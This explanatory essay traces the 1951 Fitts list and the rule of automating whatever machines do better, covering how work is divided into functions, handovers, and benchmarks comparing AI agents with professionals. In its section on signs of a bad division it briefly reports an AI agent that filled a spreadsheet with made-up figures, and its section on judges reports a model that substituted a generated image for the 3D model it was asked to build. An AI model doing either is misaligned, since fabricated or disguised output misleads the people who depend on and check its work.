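# Automating a Task When the Machine Outperforms People: The Rule, How to Apply It and Where It Fails

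## The rule and where it came from

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide which functions people will perform, which ones machines will perform and which the two will perform together. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and designers use it for cockpits, factories, power stations and cars. One rule has been part of the subject almost from the start: automate a function if the machine performs it better than people, and otherwise do not. The rule goes back to a study of American air traffic control that ten psychologists finished in 1951. Sixty years later, two researchers at Delft University of Technology, who thought critics had treated the study unfairly, gave the rule its plainest wording.

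A function here means a piece of a system's work with a product that someone can specify regardless of who or what does the work. Choosing the gear is one of the functions in driving a car. Its product is an engine running at a speed that suits the road and the load, whether a driver moves a lever or a gearbox shifts by itself. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for human factors, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. An automatic gearbox meets this definition because it takes over the choice of gear, though it leaves the steering and the choice of destination to the driver. Wider definitions also include work that a person could conceivably have done but never did.

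A carmaker who follows the rule will fit an automatic gearbox if it chooses gears better than drivers do. But the gearbox might shift more smoothly than most drivers and still cost more to build than a manual one, and a practised driver might do better than it on an icy hill. The rule can't be applied until someone has chosen a measure and decided which drivers to compare the gearbox with.

Regulators still expect designers to make such decisions openly. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the human factors of a reactor design, they examine twelve elements, one of which covers function allocation. The NRC defines function allocation as assigning tasks to people or machines to use the particular strengths of each, which is very close to the thinking of 1951.

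### The comparison of 1951

The psychologists' client was the Air Navigation Development Board, a US body that was planning the next generation of air traffic control. Because all aircraft bound for one airport had to use the same runway, controllers held arrivals in stacks during heavy traffic and usually moved only one aircraft at a time from one altitude to the next. Delays occasionally reached several hours. New radar and computing equipment seemed likely to reduce these delays, and the Board wanted a plan for research on human abilities to accompany it.

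Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, directed the work. He and nine colleagues began in June 1950. They interviewed operating staff, surveyed sixty controllers and wrote a first draft over ten days in late August. More than twenty-five outside experts then criticised the drafts. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) runs to 84 pages and mostly covers research on displays, voice communication, vision from the cockpit and the testing of whole systems. The comparison of people with machines takes up only a few pages of the third chapter.

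There they described four possible futures for the human controller. Control might become fully automatic, with no operator. People might monitor automatic equipment and step in when it failed, or perform certain critical functions while semi-automatic machinery did the rest. Or they might go on running the system much as before, with better displays, computers and communication links. Choosing among these futures required a general idea of what people and machines each do better. Fitts and his colleagues offered eleven statements on this, which engineers now call the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

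The table lists all eleven, with slightly shortened wording. The two columns are separate lists, so entries in the same row are not pairs.

| People appeared to surpass the machines of 1951 at | Machines of 1951 appeared to surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
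| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods, and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Handling highly complex operations, that is, doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries are based on measurements. The authors noted that the human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night, and a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky at a quarter of a mile. No microphone of the time matched the ear at low energies. The measurements of speed favoured machines. In flight experiments from 1947, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to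 level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a movement when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground. An automatic pilot would have responded much sooner. The authors thought it was clear that machines doing routine work make fewer errors, respond more uniformly and do not get bored.

Other entries rest on argument and example. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under varying amounts of dust, and engineers had built no instrument that versatile. The authors attributed judgement to memory. An experienced controller who meets an emergency unlike any earlier one can still draw on similar cases, including some he has only heard about. The authors' example of inductive reasoning, which means forming a general principle from many particular facts, was the original idea behind Einstein's theory, and they knew of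 no machine that could do anything of the kind. They thought machines were better at short-term memory because machines can completely clear what they have stored. People have trouble clearing their minds for the next task, and a controller cannot be sure that a pilot has noticed and remembered a particular fact, so controllers often ask pilots to confirm it.

Fitts and colleagues admitted that they could prove little of this. They wrote that the information was fairly complete on some points, but that on others their statements were "little better than informed opinions". For instance, they suspected that people cope with overload better than machines do, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down in disasters when human operators would probably have got some calls through, but they declined to generalise from this example.

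Both columns of the list compare people with "present-day" machines, and the study warns that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". It says the comparisons "provide a starting point", but designers would need far more specific information about how people perform particular tasks before they could settle the best division of labour. The first of the study's nine research objectives was therefore to find out the relative abilities of people and machines. It began with questions about what standard of performance to expect from people on a given task, how much individuals vary, and how to measure a person in terms that permit a fair comparison with a particular machine.

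The authors also told planners to weigh several things separately from the comparison: technical feasibility, money, training, equipment maintenance, and how many years a controller can keep doing the job. They cautioned that people monitor automatic equipment poorly and lose skills they seldom use.

### From a list to a rule

Fitts and colleagues came close to turning a list of strengths into an instruction when they observed that engineers who set out to build a machine for a task have normally already judged that it will work "better, faster, or more reliably" than a person would. They added that few rules existed for making such decisions.

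The rule itself comes from de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, an article that went online in 2011 and into print in 2014. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou had a puzzle to explain. Critics had called the list outdated, static and blind to context, and some held that people and machines are too unlike to compare at all. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions had found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique of function allocation. (It has not gone away since. *Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, still treats the Fitts list as one of the subject's main reference points.)

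Their explanation was that the list, whatever its faults, had captured the most important regularity of automation: "if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated", and if it does not, automating makes no sense. By surpassing they meant performing better, as measured by precision, power, speed and cost.

Cost differs from the other three. The psychologists of 1951 kept it separate from their comparison of abilities. Counting it as part of "performance" lets the rule favour a machine that works slightly worse than a person but costs a tenth as much, which is surely how many real decisions are made. It also makes the rule harder to refute, since an observer can describe almost any decision to automate as a saving of some kind.

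Several critics whom de Winter and Dodou cite had pointed out that the list ignores functions that people and machines perform equally well, and functions that neither performs well. The second half of the rule, "otherwise do not", leaves both kinds to people. That may be harmless for a tie, but if neither performs well, a designer would do better to change the function or drop it.

De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a scientific theory, using six tests that cognitive scientists use to judge their models.

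- **Plausibility.** Performance, they argued, is a believable main motive for automating, even though the list leaves out job satisfaction, learning, differences between individuals and much else.
- **Explanatory adequacy.** The eleven statements do not contradict one another, and they fit what psychologists knew about attention, boredom and memory.
- **Interpretability.** Readers can understand the list without equations or special training.
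- **Simplicity.** Later methods often need elaborate calculation for a narrow purpose. One of them estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road in order to time the messages that systems in the car present.
- **Descriptive adequacy.** In existing systems, machines usually gather data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide, much as the list would lead one to expect.
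- **Generalisability.** A good theory also predicts cases that nobody has yet observed. Here they had the most to concede, because by 2011 computers were beating people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. They replied that people in highly automated systems still keep track of the bigger picture.

Passing the first four shows that the list is sensible and easy to use, which may be enough to explain its popularity, but whether it is true depends on the last two. The evidence on descriptive adequacy is less independent than it looks, because if designers have used the list for decades, the systems they built will resemble it even if it captures nothing deeper about automation.

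It is also unclear whether the defence describes designers' decisions or advises on them. De Winter and Dodou present the list as an explanation of decisions that designers have already made, "not to be used to guide engineering decisions". But they also write that a function "must" be automated and that performance "should" be the main driving force, which most readers will take as advice. The description and the advice need different evidence. A study of existing systems could show that designers do automate whatever machines do better. Showing that they are right to do so requires examining how the systems then perform, because designers could follow the rule everywhere and often regret it.

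Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of the advice in *Fitts' List Revisited*. They asked 26 people to grind simulated damage off a surface with a rotary tool on a robot arm, as quickly as possible and without grinding the undamaged parts. According to the list, the person should position the tool, which takes perception and adaptability, and the robot should press it down with a steady force. Each participant tried that division, the reverse, fully manual work, and a version in which the robot did everything while the participant watched for errors.

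The division that followed the list worked better than the reverse. When the person positioned and the robot pressed, the median damage to sound surface was 21 points, against 12,368 when they swapped roles, and participants found the first arrangement less frustrating and more useful. Completion times were about the same. But neither division improved on fully manual work, which had a median time of 110 seconds and median damage of zero. The robot working alone was fastest, at 91 seconds, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real workshop, because the researchers had programmed its path in advance and tuned it close to human physical limits.

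The list was therefore a good guide to how to split the task, but splitting it had no clear benefit for speed or accuracy. The robot's pressing did spare participants physical effort. A designer would have reason to automate the force only if they counted strain as part of performance, along with time and damage.

### How the list has aged

Fitts later criticized the list. In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, he wrote that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". In the same article, he argued that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers can then presumably build a machine that performs it as well or better. He thought the lack of such a machine only showed how much psychologists still had to explain.

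On this view, the human column was bound to shrink as psychology advanced. It has shrunk, but mostly because engineers trained machines on large amounts of data to recognise patterns and generalise from examples, without first working out how people do it.

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans on each of the list's eleven statements. Overall, respondents favoured machines on three abilities that the list had credited to humans: detection, perception and long-term memory. They still favoured humans on improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement. The survey recorded beliefs and did not test machines against people. De Winter and Hancock also found that the 1951 text had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements.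 It noted, for example, that instruments can respond to energy outside the range of human eyes and ears.

Machines have since begun to rival people on the other three entries as well. Between 2023 and 2026, leading AI systems passed the measured scores of human experts on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering tests and structured diagnosis, all of which draw on induction or judgement. AI now also competes with people at the flexible, inventive work that the psychologists of 1951 reserved for them. Fortune (2025) describes an experiment in which business professors at New York University and Emory University compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, by experts with AI editing, and by AI alone. Those made by AI alone did best and raised the click rate by 19% in an online trial. Human judgement still helps, as the same article reports that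 experienced lawyers get the most out of the AI model Claude because they write better prompts and can better assess its answers. People also keep a clearer lead in physical skill, which has no entry of its own on the list.

These reversals make the list outdated far more than they undermine the rule, which doesn't specify in advance whether people or machines are better at a function. When a machine overtakes people at a function, the same rule gives a different answer. Applying the rule is laborious, and the order of the steps matters. A designer first divides the work into functions that can be compared, then measures people and machines on the same function. Driverless cars are an unusually public example of such a measurement. The designer then decides who should do the work by weighing the harm from each side's errors and considering what else the people could do with their time. For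 some functions it makes more sense to assign each case separately, with the machine passing certain cases to a person. For others, a person and a machine contribute to the same result, and their separate scores may not predict how well they will do together. The designer next considers how the machine will change the jobs of the people who remain, and only then judges how much the rule has settled.

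## Dividing the work into functions

The rule compares people with machines one function at a time, so the first step is to divide the job into functions. Two designers who divide the same job differently can reach opposite conclusions about what to automate, even if they agree on every measurement.

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (NUREG/CR-3331, 1983) gives an unusually explicit account of how to divide work into functions. Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote it for the NRC after two years of research into which control-room work should go to operators and which to automatic equipment. The study defines a function by its product, the parts of the plant it uses, and the operating states in which the plant performs it.

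One example of a function is producing steam. Its product is the steam, and its parts are the reactor, the steam generator, the pressurizer, the feedwater system and the control system. Its states include normal running, running with some equipment degraded, and certain tests. A product can also be information, as when the control room keeps the grid dispatcher informed.

A designer needs all three parts of the definition. A list of equipment isn't enough, because the feedwater system helps both to produce steam and to cool the core. The product isn't enough either, because an operator who copes easily with a function at steady power may struggle with it during an emergency shutdown, when many other things need attention. A comparison between operator and machine in one state may therefore not hold in the other.

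Pulliam and colleagues also distinguish functions the plant needs to run from functions that make it more reliable. An emergency power supply, for example, adds nothing to output on an ordinary day, so anyone who measured performance by ordinary output would conclude that it hardly matters whether a person or a machine controls it.

Designers divide the work by trial and error. They propose a set of functions, then look for suitable equipment for each one, a split between people and machines, and a workable job for the operators. If they can't find these, they divide the work again. They stop when they have enough detail to start choosing components. Some systems theorists wanted designers to describe functions only in the abstract until the division was finished, to keep all options open. Pulliam and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people can only think about future capabilities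 in terms of technology they already know. They were probably right, but if so, a designer's idea of the equipment influences the division from the start.

### The ventilation of Grand Tower No. 2

Something like this happened when they demonstrated the method on the heating and ventilation of "Grand Tower No. 2", an imaginary plant assembled from the documents of a real reactor design. They divided the system level by level: the whole plant, one building, the air supply to parts of that building, and finally a single fan with its filters, which produced filtered air within a specified range of flow. At that level they could easily say what the equipment did and what the operator did. The equipment displayed the fan's status and sounded alarms. The operator read the displays, acknowledged the alarms, worked the fan's switch and checked that the fan had started properly.

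They had hoped to discover functions that cut across the equipment. Instead, their functions closely followed the engineers' existing breakdown of the hardware.

Three human factors analysts, with help from a design engineer, then judged five of the functions on three criteria: the mental work each required, the strain it put on the operator, and whether the operator had enough information and involvement to understand what was going on. They found no significant problem in eight of the fifteen judgements.

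| Function | The panel's criticisms |
|---|---|
| Supply filtered air within a specified range of flow | Decoding the alarms takes too much effort, and needless alarms cause stress |
| Keep the discharged air above 50°F | None |
| Keep the discharged air below 104°F | Alarms are likely to come during other emergencies, and operators understand the cooling poorly |
| Filter particles and radioactivity from the exhaust air | After an alarm, the operator has to telephone someone to learn the state of the filters |
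| Test whether part of the system can hold negative pressure | The displays are more complex than the equipment, and operators cannot promptly report the pressure |

A designer might easily have treated the two temperature limits as one function: keeping the air between 50°F and 104°F. The panel had no complaints about the lower limit but two about the upper one, and a single judgment on the combined function would have obscured this difference.

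The exercise was only a demonstration, using a mock-up of the control room and designers in place of operators, and Pulliam and colleagues did not consider the procedure ready for regulators to use. The panel wanted a machine to decode the alarms, but a plant engineer on the panel dissented, saying that the number of alarms was normal for the industry and did not confuse well-trained operators.

### More than one way to divide

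Pulliam and colleagues admit that designers can divide most systems in more than one way. They write that one division may be better than another, but that any of them is acceptable if the resulting system does what it is meant to do, and that the best division is the one most useful for making design decisions. This is sensible advice for someone designing a plant, but it means the rule can give different answers for the same system, depending on how the designer divides it.

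How a designer divides a task can change which parts the rule automates, even when the abilities of the software and the operator stay the same. Suppose that handling an alarm involves interpreting it and then choosing a response. Software misinterprets 1% of alarms and chooses the wrong response to 6%, while an operator misinterprets 3% and chooses the wrong response to 2%. If the designer treats handling an alarm as one function, the operator makes fewer errors, about 5% against 7%, so under the rule the operator keeps the whole job. If the designer treats interpreting and responding as two functions, the software takes over the interpreting, and total errors fall to about 3%.

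Dividing the work by operating state can have the same effect. An automatic gearbox that selects gears better than drivers do over a whole year will also select them on icy hills, where drivers may do better, unless the designer has made driving on ice a separate case.

Both examples seem to favour finer divisions, since each division gives the designer another chance to pick the better performer. But each division may also create a handover, and the 3% in the alarm example holds only if the software's reading reaches the operator without loss.

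### Handovers and chains

Suppose a company processes invoices in three steps: reading each invoice, matching it to an order and entering the payment. A machine makes errors 1% of the time when reading, 4% when matching and 1% when entering. A person makes errors 2% of the time when matching, but does worse than the machine on the other two steps. Each handoff between machine and person causes errors another 1.5% of the time, because details go missing or someone misreads them.

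| Arrangement | Reading | Handover | Matching | Handover | Payment | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer at each step | 1% (machine) | 1.5% | 2% (person) | 1.5% | 1% (machine) | 7% |
| Machine throughout | 1% | none | 4% | none | 1% | 6% |

Applying the rule step by step assigns the matching to the person, which makes the whole process worse. The person's error rate on matching is two percentage points lower, but the two handovers this requires add three points. (Adding the percentages slightly overstates the totals. If the errors are independent, the exact totals are 6.8% with the split and 5.9% without it.) Splitting the work would reduce errors only if each handover added less than 1%.

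The order of the steps matters too. If the step on which the machine errs 4% of the time came last, the person could take it over after a single handover, and the total error rate would be 5.5%, lower than the machine's alone. The calculation also assumes that nobody catches an earlier mistake. A person who noticed misread invoices while matching them could easily offset the errors that the handovers add.

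The economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, modeling a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, checking each result and retrying until one is right. AI can also run several consecutive steps as a "chain", and the worker then checks only the final output. A chain fails more often than a single step because every step in it has to succeed, but each attempt needs only one check.

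Their numerical example has three steps, with times in arbitrary units. The last column is the time for one check divided by the chance of success.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time using AI for this step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI runs all three as a chain, an attempt succeeds only about 26% of the time, so the worker needs nearly four attempts on average. But each attempt takes only 4 units to check, so the total is 15.6. The arrangement with the lowest total therefore gives AI the second step, even though a person is almost twice as fast at it.

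The chain's advantage depends heavily on how much effort the final check takes. Checking the first step on its own takes 25 units, but when that step is part of the chain, a 4-unit check of the last output is assumed to catch the first step's errors too. Demirer and colleagues assume, for instance, that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it. They point out that chains can still be worthwhile if longer ones take somewhat longer to check, but in their example the chain loses its advantage over the split once a check takes more than about 9 units. The assumption is easier to accept for a program that visibly works or fails than for a report with a hard-to-spot mistake in its data.

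In the model, the order of the steps can also determine whether a firm uses AI at all. In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can run them as a chain, which reduces the total to about 24.

Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this in practice. They combined task lists for 872 American occupations with records of what people use Claude for. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. When they compared similar tasks across occupations, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was too. The occupational data do not record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to supply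 it. For this reason, they also examined 525 groups of business activities whose order practitioners had written down. In those groups, firms' use of AI appeared lower where the suitable steps were scattered, but the occupational data showed no clear effect of this kind. These correlations do not show that the arrangement of steps caused the use of AI.

The paper's separate account of handovers between workers can help in choosing where to divide a job. The natural places to divide it are where there is a finished design or signed-off specification to pass on. Elsewhere, the next worker has to reconstruct what the previous one knew. This may be why professors wipe their own blackboards. A cheaper worker could do it, but the lecture would have to stop while someone found that worker and explained what to do. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how the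 difficulty of handovers shapes job boundaries. In the model, automation splits a job in two if the machine has standardised interfaces, which let others use its output without knowing the background.

### When one task takes time from another

Steps can also depend on each other because the same person has to divide their time among them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses this case. Its title refers to a 1993 economic model named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The paper assumes that the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so one bad task spoils the rest, and that the worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker spends the time saved on the other tasks and does them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a more popular account by Gans, gives the example of a radiologist who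 no longer has to sort routine scans and can concentrate on difficult diagnoses.

Automating a task can be justified even when the machine does it worse than the worker, because the worker gains time for the other tasks. For example, if a worker does three tasks at 80% quality each, the overall quality is the product of the three, about 51%. If a machine takes over one task at only 75% quality, but the extra time lets the worker raise the other two to 90%, the overall quality rises to about 61%, even though the worker would have kept the task under the rule.

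Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the next, so firms may have to automate several tasks together even if the machines improve gradually. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks workers still do become more valuable.

A defender of the rule could fairly reply that the designer chose the wrong functions and should have compared whole chains or whole jobs. But this makes the rule much harder to use, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps. Demirer and colleagues show that a computer can find the cheapest arrangement quickly in their basic model, but only if someone has already measured the time and success rate of every step.

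### People and AI agents on the same job

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made detailed measurements of this kind in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They gave 16 jobs in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to 48 experienced freelancers, three per job, and to four AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. They recorded every mouse click, keystroke and screen, and used a language model to group these actions into steps with a recognisable purpose.

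People and agents divided the work in much the same way, sharing 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. Their smaller steps were much less similar, because people worked in spreadsheets, slide editors and drawing tools, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design. At this level, the agents' work matched 35% of what people did when they were also programming, and only 7% of what they did otherwise. A designer can therefore compare people and agents on "make the chart", which results in a product, but hardly on "adjust the column width", which is specific to one way of doing the work.

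On jobs that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per job, compared with $0.94 or $2.39 for an open-source agent, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so this gap is weak evidence about current agents.

The researchers also tried dividing a job between a person and an agent. One agent had failed at a data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and 69% faster than a person working alone. The handover took little effort because collecting the files and analyzing them were separate steps, with a set of files to pass on between them.

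Some of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Those who gave AI a single step worked 24% faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the whole job worked 18% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. This is weak evidence, because only about a dozen people used AI, and perhaps three of them used it for the whole job. Still, it suggests that a quick look at the final output is not enough when AI does a long chain of steps.

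Checks between steps may be worthwhile. *Tendem* (2026) describes a platform on which AI does the work and passes uncertain steps to people. In the platform's own tests, it was faster than human freelancers, had a lower median price and produced better work. AI alone did some tasks quickly and cheaply, but much of its output failed to meet the requirements. People and AI may work less efficiently side by side than by taking turns. *Kolab* (2026), a study of people and agents in long workflows, found modest evidence of coordination overhead when both were active at once.

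### Signs of a bad division

A division is probably wrong if nobody can judge the quality of one of its steps separately. One of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible figures it had made up. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet might have thought the agent had extracted the data perfectly. A checker would need to compare the spreadsheet with the bills. If no such comparison is possible, the designer should join the step to its neighbour and judge their combined product.

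Being able to open each step helps people check the work. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 people used a display of an agent's separate steps to review its work, and 17 found the display helpful. One said it let them see "at which step things go wrong".

Correlated scores are another warning. *Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, found that when cashiers scanned purchases faster, they took longer to collect payment. A designer who timed only the scanning would overrate the fast cashiers and miss part of the benefit of a machine that took over one of the two tasks.

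People sometimes keep doing a step after a machine can do it, perhaps out of stubbornness or because the step teaches them something they need elsewhere. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. The gains come when machines take over the rest of the group. A designer who sees this happening should compare people and machines on the whole group.

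Handovers can also show that the work was divided in the wrong place. If explaining the state of the work takes about as long as doing the next step, the designer should move the boundary to a point where there is a finished result to hand over.

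## Measuring people and machines on the same task

After choosing a function, a designer measures how well people and the machine each perform it. This requires a criterion, the measure used to judge performance. The foreword to the 1951 air traffic study put the choice of criterion "at the core" of the enterprise, and Fitts and colleagues gave "the criterion problem" its own appendix.

The goals of air traffic control were safety and efficiency. A planner might define safety as the absence of mid-air collisions, but by the time enough collisions had occurred to compare two designs, it would be too late to change either. Researchers therefore measure things they expect to predict collisions, such as gross errors, speed, and how much a controller's performance varies from one occasion to the next. Fitts and colleagues wanted them to check these predictions at every stage, from laboratory experiments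 through simulators and field tests to daily operations. They considered a simulator valid only if people's performance on it correlated with their performance on the real task.

A carmaker has the same problem if an automatic gearbox shifts more smoothly than drivers do but burns more fuel. A designer who measured only smoothness could apply the rule correctly and still make the wrong choice.

### Which people

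Suppose a machine reads 94% of handwritten forms correctly. Whether it outperforms people depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Forms read correctly | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 88% | Automate |
| The clerks now in the job | 92% | Automate |
| Typical experienced clerks | 95% | Leave to people |
| The best clerk in the country | 99% | Leave to people |

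For an office deciding whether to buy the machine, the relevant comparison is with the people who would otherwise read the forms, usually the clerks now in the job. The performance of the best clerk in the country matters only if the office could send her every form. The performance of members of the public hardly matters, though they are usually the easiest to recruit for a test.

Fitts and colleagues distinguished people's ability, meaning their present performance, from their capability, meaning how well they could perform after the best possible training. If a week's course would raise the clerks from 92% to 95%, the machine surpasses their ability but not their capability. The office should then compare the price of the course with the price of the machine.

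Three recent tests compare AI with quite different groups of people. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with freelancers who sell their work online. They collected 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis, each with a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. An agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

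OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), compares AI with professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience. These professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

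In the third test, *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts around the world. They estimate that a world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. The AI model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

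None of these scores shows how a second person would have done on the same task. For the Remote Labor Index, researchers bought samples of finished work from freelancers, and reviewers kept only projects with a suitable result. This excludes freelancers who misunderstood the brief or never delivered, so every human result counts as a success. The 41.3% is therefore Claude's score against successful human work, which is a stricter standard than the work a client would typically get from a stranger hired online.

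The GDPval figure has the opposite bias, because it counts ties in the machine's favour. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) breaks down an earlier score of 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time and win or tie 57% of the time. Parity on this measure is therefore somewhat above 50%. The rule also treats ties differently from wins, because a machine that merely equals people should replace them only if it is cheaper or faster.

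The experts who supplied the physics problems also supplied the solutions, often by adapting calculations from their own recent papers, and some used AI to help. No independent group of physicists took the test. Such a group would be hard to assemble, since Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Their conclusion that the best agents calculate as well as world experts is plausible, but it relies on an estimate of how well the experts would do.

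### Inputs, tools and time

A designer should test the person and the machine under the conditions each would have on the job, even if those conditions differ. A clerk who uses a magnifying glass at work should be allowed one in the test, even though the machine can't use one, and the machine should run at its normal speed rather than the clerk's.

The early Remote Labor Index runs fell short of this standard. Brand and Burnham report that the agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, while the freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours. The agents' low scores partly reflected these limits. The organisers later gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

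Chandra and colleagues tested every agent with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without. The test without search shows how much physics a model has absorbed, which interests model developers. The test with search is more useful to a physicist choosing an assistant, because researchers would leave search on.

Instructions are an input too. The tasks in GDPval come with all the necessary context, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants and find the right files. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the model they tested did worse. If staff receive vague requests, the test should give the machine the same ones.

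Researchers often leave out such details when they describe how they tested people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and 47 gave a score for it. Only one stated a time limit for the people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers of the other reports can't tell whether a person missed a detail in a picture because they had too little time to study it.

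The problem extends beyond images. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations against a checklist and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, sets out what a developer should disclose about a human baseline:

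- how many people took part, their qualifications, and how the researchers recruited them
- what resources they could use, and other conditions of the test
- their results, and any differences between their test and the machine's

A developer who has no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. An office that tests a machine on its own work could use the same list, since anyone who repeats the test later will need every item.

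### Who decides what is correct

Some functions have an answer that anyone can check. The rest need judges, who can favour one side. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore removed the labels showing which work was human and which was machine, but their graders may still have recognised the machines by style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index know which work is human, because they use it as the reference when deciding whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

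Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring guides for each project. They dropped them because a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. An overall judgement avoids this problem but depends more on the person making it.

Judges agreed more than 94% of the time on the Remote Labor Index and 71% of the time on GDPval. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because only 2.5% of the work passes. Two judges who each passed that share at random would still agree about 95% of the time, since both would reject nearly everything. The contests in GDPval are closer, and the 71% suggests that competent professionals often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. A narrow lead on such a measure is therefore a weak reason to reorganise an office.

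Human judges are slow and expensive. Each GDPval comparison took a professional more than an hour, so evaluators are strongly tempted to use an AI judge instead. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to do this for the Remote Labor Index. The organisers adjusted an AI judge until its results matched human judgements of older models, then applied it to two newer ones. It passed more than twice as many projects as human judges did, 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

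For example, one project called for realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and made an attractive picture with an image generator rather than from the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, and the AI judge was weak at that kind of work. The judge still ranked the machines in roughly the right order, so it could show which of two was better, but not whether either was good enough.

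In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. If they had relied on the original answer key, they would have scored Astra too low.

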